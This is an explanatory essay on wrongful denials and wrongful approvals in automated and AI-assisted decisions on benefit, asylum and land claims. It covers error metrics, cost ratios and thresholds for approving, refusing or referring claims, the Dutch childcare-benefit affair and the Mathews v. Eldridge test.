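# Wrongful denial and wrongful approval when AI helps decide claims to benefits, asylum and land

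## How entitlement claims are decided, and the two ways to get one wrong

An entitlement claim asks a public body for something the law may already owe the claimant, such as an unemployment payment, food aid, a disability pension, protection as a refugee, or title to a piece of land. An official decides whether the facts meet the conditions set by legislation or a treaty, and if they do, the claim should succeed. Governments decide millions of these claims. Roughly one American adult in eight drew unemployment benefits in 2020, according to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a law-review study of how US states run their benefits offices. Public bodies have more files than their staff can handle, so they have given a good part of the work to software.

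A decision can be wrong in two ways. A *wrongful denial* refuses, cuts or stops something a person is entitled to. A *wrongful approval* grants a claim to someone who isn't entitled to it. Both can do harm. A worker whose benefit never arrives may miss a rent payment, and US states paid an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion on fraudulent unemployment claims during the pandemic, about 11 to 15% of all the unemployment benefits they paid.

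### From application to appeal

A worker in the United States who leaves her job to look after a sick relative and wants unemployment insurance applies to a state agency and explains how and why the job ended. She may first ask the agency's chatbot whether she qualifies. Ho and colleagues put eleven questions to each of five state chatbots that ran on generative AI. All five did well on reasons for quitting but struggled with calculations and dates. Florida's gave the right formula, which requires total earnings of 1.5 times those in the best quarter, but then said that $7,000 was too little for someone who earned $3,000 in her best quarter, when $4,500 would have been enough. A claimant who believes such an answer may never apply, and then there is no refusal for anyone to review.

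The agency next gathers evidence. It notifies the employer, who may answer that she quit without good reason. If the two accounts differ, an adjudicator has to question one side or both, which can take weeks. Asylum and land claims go through much the same stages, with an interview transcript or an old deed as evidence instead of a payslip.

Much of the software in use works at this stage, fetching and comparing records. *Data matching* checks a claimant's answers against other records and flags disagreements; Georgia's food-aid agency does this when households renew. An official told Robles (2026), in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*, that the US Social Security Administration can now obtain structured medical records for a disability claim within seconds or minutes. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), Automated Decision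 Support assembles a veteran's dates and places of service and shows staff which conditions the claim already meets. Paul Shute, who once directed benefits automation at the VA, told The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, that gathering and making sense of evidence took up most of the time a claim was pending, and that the decision itself was among the quickest steps. VA officials told Congress that average processing time had fallen from 141 days in January 2025 to 81, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026).

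Two legal rules, which people often confuse, govern what happens when the evidence is thin. The *burden of proof* determines which side must produce evidence and loses if it does not. The *standard of proof* determines how likely a fact must be before the decision-maker treats it as established. If the burden lies on our worker and nobody produces evidence about the relative's illness, she loses, however low the standard. If she sends a doctor's letter that makes her account 60% likely, she wins if the standard is "more likely than not" and loses if it is near certainty. Both rules reflect an *error preference*, the law's choice of which mistake to risk when the evidence leaves doubt. This choice is explicit for veterans' claims, which are decided for the claimant when the evidence is equally persuasive on both sides, as the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions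 for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) notes.

At the assessment stage, a person or a system compares the evidence with the legal conditions. A *rule engine* does this with written if-then conditions. A *risk score* is a number, usually from a model trained on past cases, that estimates how likely a claim is to be valid or fraudulent. Either can sort claims into queues. Connecticut uses a bot to separate food-aid renewals with changes from those without. The average time to a decision rose after the state introduced the bot, and officials suspected that poorly trained staff did not trust it and repeated its work.

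Language models produce prose instead of a flag or a number. The UK Home Office has two such tools for asylum casework. One summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and the other finds and summarises policy notes on the claimant's country. In pilots they saved 23 and 37 minutes a case respectively, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Specialists who read every interview summary beforehand withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The summariser went into operation in April 2026. The minister responsible told Parliament that decision-makers must still read all the evidence (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). But a legal opinion reported by the immigration-law site EIN points out that both tools give the decision-maker new text to read, whereas an index would only direct them to existing documents.

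To turn a score into a decision, an agency needs a *threshold*, the estimated probability of validity above which it approves a claim. The scores can be read as probabilities only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of claims scored at 70% are valid, for example. An agency may also set a *referral band*, a range of scores for which a person examines the claim instead of the software deciding it. Wisconsin's unemployment agency, facing a backlog of hundreds of thousands of claims in the pandemic, had Google train a model that scored claims on hold. The tool either lifted the hold, which released the benefit, or left the claim for staff. This is *one-way automation*, a design in which software may approve a claim but only a person may refuse it. The VA's rule engine for death benefits works the same way. It reads scanned death certificates and application forms, grants the claims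 its rules allow and writes the letters without human involvement, and sends all other claims to staff.

Software that cannot refuse a claim can still lead to a wrongful refusal, because the person who decides may rely on a file that the software put together badly. Officials tend to describe such tools as harmless to claimants. A senior VA official told Congress that Automated Decision Support "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim". But *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that, according to VA employees, an automated tool for speeding up claims review makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

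The claimant then gets a notice of the decision. US law requires the VA to list the issues it decided, the evidence and law it considered and any findings in the claimant's favour, and to explain how to see the evidence. A refusal must also identify which conditions the claim failed to meet. From two samples of 80 automated grants of death benefits, the VA Office of Inspector General estimated that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 in a year had a legal or procedural defect, although the evidence supported most of the grants. Most of the decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. At least 7,000 notices left out the favourable findings, which bind later decision-makers unless there is clear evidence against them. These omissions may not matter to a widow who has her pension, but a claimant who is refused needs this information to contest the decision. In Britain, the Home Office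 does not tell asylum claimants that AI has summarised their case, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group.

The last stage is appeal, where our worker or her former employer can take the determination to a hearing before an administrative law judge. Nevada engaged Google to build a tool that reads hearing transcripts and documents and recommends a ruling for a human referee to review, reportedly in five minutes rather than the hours the work used to take. *Suspensive effect* is the rule that the authority may not carry out a refusal or removal while an appeal is pending. It lets an asylum seeker stay in the country and keeps existing benefit payments going, but it does little for a new applicant like our worker, who isn't receiving payments yet.

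### Counting the errors

"Wrongful denial" and "wrongful approval" are clearer here than the usual statistical terms, "false positive" and "false negative", because "positive" means whatever a system is designed to detect. A fraud detector's false positive is an honest claimant flagged as suspicious, who may go unpaid, while an eligibility check's false positive is an ineligible person who gets the money. Two teams in one agency could each report a false positive rate of 5% and be describing opposite harms.

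Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 7,000 are valid. Its procedure, process A, refuses 5% of the valid claims and approves 10% of the invalid ones.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 6,650 | 350 | 7,000 |
| Invalid claims | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| Total | 6,950 | 3,050 | 10,000 |

Process A decides 9,350 claims correctly, an accuracy of 93.5%, but 350 of its 3,050 refusals, or 11.5%, are wrong. Those 350 people are also 5% of everyone with a valid claim. The 5% is the risk that a person with a valid claim is refused, and the 11.5% is the chance that a given refusal letter is a mistake.

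The second figure also depends on who applies. If process A is unchanged but 9,000 of the 10,000 claims are valid, it wrongly refuses 450 people and rightly refuses 900. A third of its refusals are then mistakes, even though its accuracy has risen to 94.5%.

Michigan's MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment fraud, led the state to accuse about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, mostly without human review. A later analysis found that 93% of its fraud determinations were wrong. California stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a vendor's software had marked as possibly fraudulent, and about 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate. Like the 11.5%, both error rates are shares of the people flagged, so they don't show what share of all honest claimants were wrongly flagged.

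Measured accuracy also depends on whether it is counted by issue or by claim. According to Government Executive, the VA reported in 2026 that its accuracy was 94% by issue and 83.31% by claim. The second figure is lower because one claim can raise several issues, and a mistake on any of them makes the whole claim count as wrong. If a claim raises three independent issues, each with a 94% chance of a correct decision, the chance that all three are decided correctly is about 83%.

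An *error profile* describes a process more fairly than accuracy alone. It gives the rates of wrongful denial and wrongful approval, in total and by group. Deciding which of two profiles is better also requires a *cost ratio*, the number of wrongful approvals considered as bad as one wrongful denial. Plain accuracy counts both errors equally, which sets the ratio at one, usually without anyone having chosen it.

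### Denials that do not look like denials

Many claims do not end in the clean yes or no shown in the table. Before the pandemic, about 90% of first unemployment payments went out within three weeks. The rate then fell to nearly 50%, and around 250,000 initial applicants waited more than 70 days. If the money comes in week eleven, the file records a correct approval, even though the claimant went without the money until then, just as she would have after a refusal.

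A partial award can work the same way. In *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, Brown, Richardson and colleagues describe the case of Bradley Ledgerwood, an Arkansas man with cerebral palsy who received 56 hours of paid home care a week based on a nurse's assessment. The state then adopted an allocation tool that cut his care to 32 hours, though his condition had not changed, and his family began to consider a nursing home. A count of approvals would still have included him. The VA's death-benefit engine can only grant claims, yet some of its awards left out a supplement for surviving spouses who need a caregiver.

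A *procedural denial* is a refusal for a missed deadline, a missing document or a failed data match, without a finding that the person is ineligible. US food aid requires an interview, often available only in working hours, and studies commonly cite the interview as the largest barrier to taking part. The federal government audits refusals in this programme, and in 2023 it classed 45% of them as inaccurate or procedurally improper, up from 34% in 2019. Not all of those households necessarily qualified, because a faulty notice is enough for a refusal to fail the audit. The figure also omits some households that did qualify. If a household missed its interview and got a proper letter, auditors class the refusal as correct even if its income was low enough to qualify.

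### Simple rules and newer systems

Many of the well-known cases involve rules, formulas and data matches rather than anything a computer scientist would call machine learning. Idaho's tool for setting disability care budgets consisted of a form, a formula and a database. An assessor scored how much help a person needed with eating or dressing and typed in the scores, and the tool calculated a budget. Brown and colleagues report that when recipients sued, a federal judge found that the state had developed the formula from a small, unrepresentative data set, that copying the scores invited human error, and that nobody audited whether the budgets met people's needs. The state also skipped the annual recalibration it knew the tool required.

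A textbook chapter, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, distinguishes this kind of automation, in which programmers put existing rules into code, from software that imitates past human judgements and software that learns new rules from data. Coding existing rules can still go wrong, because programmers mistranslate policy or settle ambiguities they have no authority to settle, and the finished program considers only the facts it has fields for. In one system for allotting carers, an assessor recorded that a client who was an amputee had no foot problems. A caseworker would have seen at once that this was absurd, but without a caseworker the client may have nobody to tell.

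Newer systems have most of the same problems, because they read the same forms and records and their output goes into the same letters. Some also add a new one. Wisconsin's model learned from four million claims that staff had already decided, and the agency tested it by comparing its predictions with how staff had resolved the same kinds of hold. When a prediction repeated a staff mistake, the test counted it as correct.

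In April 2020 a VA analyst reported that automated death-benefit decisions, which follow written rules, were not listing all the evidence. The department closed the report within the month and changed nothing. Inspectors later found the same fault in decisions from 2023 and 2024, then similar faults in the autumn of 2025. The problem recurred for years, but anyone who read the rules could have traced it. The VA now expects generative AI to take on document intake, classification and preliminary adjudication. Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony from the chief scientist of Congress's audit office, warns that even the designers of such systems may not fully understand how they arrive at an output, which could make errors harder to detect.

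## Weighing a wrongful denial against a wrongful approval

Suppose the agency in the earlier example can replace process A with a more lenient process B, which refuses only 2% of valid claims but approves 30% of invalid ones. On the same 10,000 claims, of which 7,000 are valid, the two compare as follows.

| | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals | All errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process A | 350 | 300 | 650 | 93.5% |
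| Process B | 140 | 900 | 1,040 | 89.6% |

A is more accurate overall, but B wrongly denies 210 fewer people and wrongly approves 600 more. If one wrongful denial is as bad as *k* wrongful approvals, A's errors are equivalent to 350*k* + 300 wrongful approvals and B's to 140*k* + 900. B does less harm when 210*k* exceeds 600, which means when *k* is above about 2.9. An agency that considers one wrongful denial as bad as three wrongful approvals should therefore switch to B, and an agency that considers it as bad as two should keep A.

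Choosing *k* requires a judgement about the harms on each side, which differ a good deal from one programme to another.

### What a wrongful denial costs

The sum of money at stake is a poor measure of harm by itself, because losing $300 a month usually hurts a person without savings more than a person with them. Timing also matters, because an appeal that takes six months won't stop an eviction two months away. Some of the harm falls on people who never claimed anything. A later payment may repair nearly all of the harm or almost none of it.

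| Wrongful denial | When harm begins | Who else bears it | What a later payment repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit refused | When the rent falls due | The household, the landlord | Most of it, if savings or credit covered the gap |
| Home-care hours cut | The same day | Relatives who take over the care | Little, since nobody can provide last month's care now |
| Drug subsidy ended | At the next prescription | Family, hospitals | The bills, but not the illness |
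| Asylum refused and the claimant deported | On arrival | Family in both countries | Possibly nothing |

Governments rarely withhold benefits at random, so much of the best evidence on these harms comes from rules that happen to treat similar people differently. One such rule affects people on Medicare, the US health insurance for older and disabled people, who also have Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. They automatically get a subsidy for prescription drugs. Those who lost Medicaid between January and June kept the subsidy until the end of that year, while those who lost it between July and December kept it until the end of the next year. *Loss of Subsidized Drug Coverage and Mortality among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2025) compared 969,606 people in the first group with 920,158 in the second. Over 17 months, the first group had the subsidy for 1.7 fewer months on average.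 In that time, 78.3 per 1,000 people in the first group died, compared with 75.3 in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2.1 to 3.9 deaths per 1,000. Among the fifth of patients who had spent the most on drugs, the difference was 5.6 per 1,000.

Four researchers who worked on that study scaled the result up to a full year without the subsidy. They treated the gap as two months and multiplied by six to get 18 extra deaths per 1,000 people (Roberts, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025, *Loss of subsidized drug coverage and mortality following Medicaid disenrollment*). This assumes that the twelfth month without help does as much harm as the first. The study also measured the effect of losing a benefit, whether or not the loss was a mistake. Some people lose Medicaid through procedural denials, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Medicaid unwinding's effects on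 dual-eligible individuals, mapped*. There is no obvious reason they would fare better than people who lost it correctly, and they may well fare worse, because they are still poor.

Cash benefits can also affect death rates. The formula for US disability insurance replaces a smaller share of past earnings above certain points, so a graph of benefits against earnings has kinks in it. In *Disability Insurance Income Saves Lives*, Gelber, Moore and colleagues (2022) looked for matching kinks in the death rate. They estimated that an extra $1,000 a year lowers the annual death rate of lower-income recipients by 0.18 to 0.35 percentage points, and found no robust effect for higher-income recipients. Everyone in the study was receiving the benefit, so the estimate compares larger payments with somewhat smaller ones, and it would be rash to extrapolate linearly to a person who gets nothing.

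Some benefit cuts do little harm that researchers can detect. A Danish reform that capped welfare benefits and added work requirements took a little over €300 a month from the average affected household. *Welfare Reform* (2025) compared the children of mothers on welfare at the time with the children of mothers on welfare a year earlier. It detected no short-run effect on school results, but children rated their well-being at school slightly lower. These families still had an income, which may be why the effects were so much milder than in the American drug study.

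Figures like these allow a rough estimate of *k*. *Saved by Medicaid*, a study of low-income American adults, puts the budget cost of extending Medicaid at $5.4 million per life saved, well below the values economists commonly place on a life. The same research found that the expansion cut new enrollees' risk of death by 21% and saved about 27,400 lives between 2010 and 2022, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows Medicaid expansion reduced mortality*. If a wrongful denial means a year without the drug subsidy, it carries a 1.8% risk of death, and 1.8% of $5.4 million is about $97,000. If a wrongful approval costs $10,000 a year, *k* is nearly 10 and B is clearly the better process. A would be better only if a wrongful approval cost more than about $34,000. The 1.8% is an extrapolation and may be too high, but the estimate also leaves out every harm short of death.

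### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, stopped their childcare benefit and told them to repay all they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes. Marriages broke up and families lost their homes (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). Social workers took between 2,000 and 3,000 children of affected parents into care. A special committee concluded that the affair had played a crucial part in these removals (Dutch News, *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price*, 2025). The committee spoke to only 35 children and 61 parents, all volunteers, so it couldn't establish how many of the removals would have happened anyway.

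In 2020 the cabinet decided to compensate the victims and expected several thousand. By the end of 2025 almost 70,000 parents had applied and the state had recognised 43,753. The finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), gives the compensation formula. A parent gets 25% of the amount lost as material damages, plus €500 for each half-year the trouble lasted, with a minimum total of €30,000. The average award is about €40,400.

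These awards are the smaller part of the total cost. The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, including €1.7 billion in basic compensation, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the lower house of parliament. The rest includes further damages, debt relief, payments to children and former partners, and an organisation that at one point had more than 2,300 full-time posts. The government expects to need up to €11.6 billion, which would be around €265,000 for each recognised parent, more than six times the average award.

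The repair also produced wrongful denials. A quick first check failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom caseworkers accepted after a fuller assessment. Judges set the compensation office a deadline for a decision 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. The minister aims to complete the financial side by the end of 2027, but Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that she is likely to miss that target and that another year would cost about €200 million.

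Some of the damage goes beyond any payment. In September 2026 families learned that, despite a promise, officials would not for now re-examine the files of all the children taken into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes a couple whose two daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from a foster family. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), the members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti put questions to the government about the ruling. A wrongful denial in the 2010s may thus still be adding to the state's costs in the 2030s, and an estimate of *k* that counted only the missing benefit would leave all of this out.

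### What a wrongful approval costs

The same repair operation may also be one of the largest recent cases of wrongful approval. Officials and other insiders told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the roughly 44,000 compensated parents were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The government had treated parents as victims if the tax office stopped their benefit without sending a letter first. Records showed that many had received letters, but the ministers in charge blocked the use of those records because they feared being accused again of treating citizens unfairly. Government auditors have since found the records reliable. The ministry replied that nobody can say how many awards were wrong without reassessing every file.

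At €30,000 or more each, 20,000 wrong awards come to at least €600 million. They also took up caseworkers' time. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that ignoring the warnings delayed help for the real victims. So wrongful approvals can harm people who are entitled to help by making them wait longer, even when the money doesn't run out.

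Suppose the programme in the running example has a fixed budget for 6,950 awards, exactly the number that A makes. B approves 7,760 claims. If the agency pays them first come, first served until the money runs out, about 6,140 awards go to people with valid claims, compared with 6,650 under A. B then leaves more entitled people unpaid and also pays more ineligible ones, so no value of *k* can justify choosing B. The ratio of 2.9 applies only where the state pays everyone it approves, as it does with most unemployment benefits and pensions. It doesn't apply to programmes with a set number of care places or homes, or to land, where approving one family's claim may dispossess another.

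Lenient checks may also attract false claims. If people learn that B is lenient and the number of invalid claims under it doubles from 3,000 to 6,000, B approves 1,800 of them. The gap in wrongful approvals between B and A then grows from 600 to 1,500, and the break-even ratio rises from 2.9 to about 7.1. Organised fraud can move quickly, as it did in American unemployment benefit schemes during the pandemic, so an agency that tests B for a few weeks on ordinary applicants will probably underestimate this effect.

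A wrongful approval may also harm the recipient if the agency later discovers the error and demands repayment. In *Mental health effects of welfare debt relief*, Koning used an eligibility cut-off to isolate the effect of a Dutch welfare office forgiving some of these debts. Relief reduced the use of mental-health medication by 1.1 percentage points, or 13.9%. An agency can avoid this harm by writing off overpayments that were its own fault, but taxpayers then bear the whole loss.

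Finally, voters who read about fraud may turn against a programme, and legislators may then cut it for everyone. This is plausible but hard to measure. But wrongful denials can also become a national scandal, as they did in the Dutch affair.

### The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

American courts have a standard way of weighing these interests when someone asks for more protection against error. It comes from the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about a man whose disability payments the government had stopped without first giving him a hearing. A court must consider three factors:

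1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguards would require.

If the test is read as arithmetic, it requires a safeguard when the harm the safeguard is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose the agency that runs process A is considering a $500 hearing before each of its 3,050 refusals, and expects the hearings to prevent 210 wrongful denials. The hearings would cost $1,525,000, or about $7,300 for each wrongful denial prevented. If a wrongful denial does more than $7,300 worth of harm, and the hearings don't lead the agency to approve many invalid claims, it should hold them.

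Eldridge lost in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Anyone who won at a later hearing received full back pay, so the Court could treat the harm as a temporary loss of income. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had already lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession. Back pay is also a weaker remedy in disability cases because many claimants are very ill. About 14% of the people who entered US disability insurance between 2006 and 2010 died within four years, according to SIEPR's *New evidence shows larger benefits*.

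The test lists the interests a court must weigh but doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so the majority and the dissent could apply the same factors and disagree. Courts applying it also judge a procedure by how it works in typical cases. If 99 wrongly refused people manage on their savings and one dies, the average harm looks modest, and a court that designs for the typical claimant may overlook the death. The test applies when the state takes something away, so it does little for someone who never applied because a chatbot told her she didn't qualify. Under the test, a hearing matters only as a means to accuracy, although people often want the chance to answer an accusation even when they expect to lose.

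### A heavy cost or a limit

Some people will object to the calculation that converted a risk of death into $97,000. They believe no saving can justify wrongly refusing someone who will die or face torture as a result, and that a very high value of *k* is no substitute for this absolute limit.

One argument for a limit on wrongful denials is that the losses are so unequal. If the cost of 600 wrongful approvals is spread over millions of taxpayers, each loses pennies. None of them has a complaint comparable to that of a woman who dies without her medicine, however many of their losses are added together. The law also entitled her to the benefit, so the state would be doing more than declining to be generous. It would be saving money by a method it knows will sometimes keep what belongs to someone else. In practice, the weight given to a wrongful denial is also easy to revise, and an agency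 that saves money on each refusal has a reason to lower it. Forecasts of catastrophe can be far too low, as when the Dutch cabinet expected several thousand victims. Refugee law comes closest to adopting a limit, because it forbids sending people back to persecution and favours the risk of protecting someone who doesn't need it over the risk of returning someone who does.

Those who prefer a heavy weight reply that any process that refuses claims will sometimes refuse a valid one, so an absolute limit on wrongful denial forbids refusing anyone. In the running example, an agency that approved all 10,000 claims unseen would make no wrongful denials and 3,000 wrongful approvals. This policy beats process B when 140*k* exceeds 2,100, which happens at any ratio *k* above 15. A heavy weight can therefore favour very lenient policies, but an absolute limit would require approving every claim even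 if three million were invalid instead of 3,000. Money also saves lives elsewhere. If preventing one more death through lenient approvals costs $50 million, and extending health insurance prevents one for $5.4 million, then a government that refuses to compare the two lets about eight more people die than it needed to. With a fixed budget, the limit can't be stated consistently, because a wrongful approval may use money that an entitled person needed to survive.

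These replies are strong against a limit on outcomes but much weaker against a limit on conduct. An agency can promise never to stop a dying patient's medicine over an unanswered letter, and never to deport anyone before a judge has looked at the case, though it can't promise never to wrongly refuse such a patient. It can always keep promises about its conduct, and their cost is finite and can be estimated in advance. Somebody does have to weigh costs to decide which promises to make, as a defender of weights will say, but a legislature can do this once and in public, before any particular patient's life is set against that year's budget. Within those limits, the agency still needs a ratio to choose between processes like A and B.

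### Who should choose the ratio

If nobody else chooses the ratio, the people who build the software will usually set it at one by default. A vendor has no authority to decide how many overpayments a missed pension is worth. The agency knows the cases, but it has a budget to protect. The choice belongs with ministers or legislators, who answer to both claimants and taxpayers, and they should publish the ratio with their reasons. They will probably need several ratios, because stopping the income someone already lives on usually does more harm than delaying a small supplement.

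One way to find out what these people think is to ask them to choose between pairs of processes. An official who prefers B to A puts *k* above 2.9. If B's wrongful approvals rise from 900 to 1,350, the break-even ratio becomes 5. If she now prefers A, her *k* is between 2.9 and 5. Concrete numbers of people work better than an abstract question about relative importance, which most of us have never had to answer.

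Past decisions also imply a ratio, even if the people who made them never thought of one. Researchers can work out where a decision-maker would draw the line if both errors counted equally, then measure how far the actual line is from there. *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (Herzog, 2016) applied this method to 28 emergency physicians judging which injured patients needed a trauma centre. For the middle 90% of them, missing a serious injury counted as much as 16 to 45 false alarms, so a patient's chances depended on who was on duty. Benefits caseworkers may differ as widely. An agency that found this among its own staff would have good reason to set the ratio openly, but it shouldn't simply adopt the average of past practice, which may reflect old pressures to save money.

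In experiments in the United States and Norway, Cappelen, Cappelen and Tungodden (2023) found that most people worry more about giving others less than they deserve than about giving them more. Opinions differed between the two countries and across the political spectrum. This suggests that most people would put *k* above 1, but the experiments don't show whether they would put it above 2.9.

The agency may not need an exact ratio. An official who puts it at 5 and one who puts it at 50 can agree that B is better than A, provided the budget is open and false claims don't multiply. They will disagree about whether to go further than B, and the official who chose 50 will have to explain why the agency should check claims at all.

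## Setting the score at which a claim is approved, refused or sent to a person

An agency that has settled on a ratio still has to turn it into a threshold. Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being valid, and let C_D be the cost of a wrongful denial and C_A the cost of a wrongful approval. Approving the claim is a mistake only if it is invalid, so the expected cost of approving is (1 − *p*) × C_A. Refusing it is a mistake only if it is valid, so the expected cost of refusing is *p* × C_D. The agency should approve when the first cost is no greater than the second, which works out as

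*p* ≥ C_A / (C_A + C_D).

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the answer.

| One wrongful denial is as bad as | Approve when *p* is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 wrongful approval | 0.50 |
| 9 wrongful approvals | 0.10 |
| 99 wrongful approvals | 0.01 |

If a wrongful denial counts as 9 times as bad as a wrongful approval, the agency approves a claim that has only a 15% chance of being valid. Refusing 100 such claims would cause 15 wrongful denials, which are as bad as 135 wrongful approvals, while approving them all would cause 85 wrongful approvals. An auditor who opens only one of these files may still find the approval absurd.

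*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard statement of the rule. In its general version, the cost of each error is the difference between the cost of the wrong decision and that of the right one, so an agency has to decide what to include. Suppose a wrongful denial does $30,000 worth of harm but saves the agency a $10,000 payment, and a wrongful approval costs $10,000. If the agency ignores the saving, the ratio of the two costs is 3 and the threshold is 0.25. If it subtracts the saving, the ratio is 2 and the threshold is 0.33. The agency should not count the saving as a gain, because it owed the money.

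Elkan also points out that an option is never worth choosing if another costs no more in every case. If a budget office records payments but not hardship, refusing a claim costs it nothing, whether or not the claim is valid, and approving one always costs money, so its best policy is to refuse everyone. Lenders can leave rejected applicants out of their calculations, as one of the two cost tables in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) does, and still have a reason to approve loans, because repaid loans earn a profit, whereas a pension agency earns nothing from a pension it correctly pays.

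### Sending doubtful claims to a person

Suppose the agency can also send a claim, at a cost of *r*, to a reviewer who is always right. Let C_A = 1, C_D = 9 and *r* = 0.3. The agency should choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

| Probability that the claim is valid | Approve | Refuse | Refer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.30 | Refuse |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Refer |
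| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.30 | Refer |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 7.20 | 0.30 | Approve |

Approving beats referring when 1 − *p* is no more than 0.3, so the software should approve at 0.70 or above. Refusing beats referring when 9*p* is no more than 0.3, so it should refuse only at about 0.033 or below. Claims with scores between these two thresholds go to a person. In general, this band runs from *r*/C_D to 1 − *r*/C_A. It narrows as *r* rises and, in this example, closes at *r* = 0.9, where even for the most doubtful claim the expected loss from review equals that from the better of approving and refusing.

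This is a version of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for the case where both errors are equally bad. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the rule doesn't require exact probabilities. If the cut-off for approval is 0.80, it makes no difference whether a claim's true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The scores have to be accurate near the cut-offs.

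Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they perform like process A in the running example, refusing 5% of valid claims and approving 10% of invalid ones. Referring a claim then costs 0.3 for the review, 0.45*p* for wrongful denials and 0.1 × (1 − *p*) for wrongful approvals, or 0.4 + 0.35*p* altogether. The software should now approve at about 0.44 and refuse at about 0.046. It should therefore approve a claim with an even chance of being valid, which it would refer if reviewers were perfect. If the reviewers are harsher and refuse 20% of valid claims, the cut-off for approval falls to about 0.22. Sending more claims to people when the stakes are high therefore makes sense only if those people are good at the job. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), a benchmark that includes loan defaults, machine breakdowns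 and hospital discharges, human review stopped saving money once reviewers were wrong about 18% of the time, though the exact figure depends on the benchmark's assumed costs.

Reviewers can also run out of time. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) handles this by capping the share of cases that the software may refer, instead of setting a penalty for each referral. Under such a cap, the agency should refer the claims for which review saves the most. With perfect reviewers, review saves 0.6 on a claim scored 0.10 but only 0.2 on a claim scored 0.50. A shortage of reviewers therefore has the same effect as a higher *r*. If the shortage is equivalent to raising *r* to 0.6, the software approves claims scored 0.40 or higher and refuses those scored 0.067 or lower.

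The right cut-offs depend on reviewers' workload, so an agency that sets them in a quiet month will have the wrong ones in a busy month. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models the burden of a referral as changing with the reviewers' queue, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers' accuracy as changing with the work they have already done. Claimants bear some of the burden of referral too. If waiting harms people with valid claims, *r* is higher for a claim that is probably valid, which is another reason to approve it without review.

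Better tools might make review cheaper. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated second checks on US food-aid cases before payment. Reviewers can use a risk score to choose which case to open, but not to locate the errors in it. The simulation assumed they would spend ten minutes searching one part of the case, such as earnings, and have a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. An AI flag identifies a particular discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip, and the simulation assumed reviewers would need five minutes and have an 80% chance of correcting it. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with flags. This advantage held under many different assumptions, but the result still depends on assumptions, including that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its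 flags would be right. Flags also can't reveal income from a job the claimant never mentioned.

### When a score of 0.10 does not mean 10%

This arithmetic fails if the scores are badly calibrated. Suppose the software gives a score of 0.05 to a group of claims of which 20% are valid. At a ratio of 9, an agency without reviewers refuses them. If a wrongful approval counts as 1 unit of harm, refusing them does an average of 1.8 units per claim, while approving them would have done 0.8. Elkan notes that some simple models rank claims in roughly the right order but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The agency can still use such a model if it investigates a sample of claims at each score and sets the threshold at the score where the share of valid claims reaches 10%.

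This is harder when the ratio is high. At a ratio of 99, the threshold is 0.01. If investigators examine 100 claims with scores near 0.01 and find that none is valid, the true share of valid claims could still be almost 3%, and at 3% the agency should approve them. To refuse such claims safely, it would first need to investigate many hundreds that look hopeless, and few agencies would want to pay for that.

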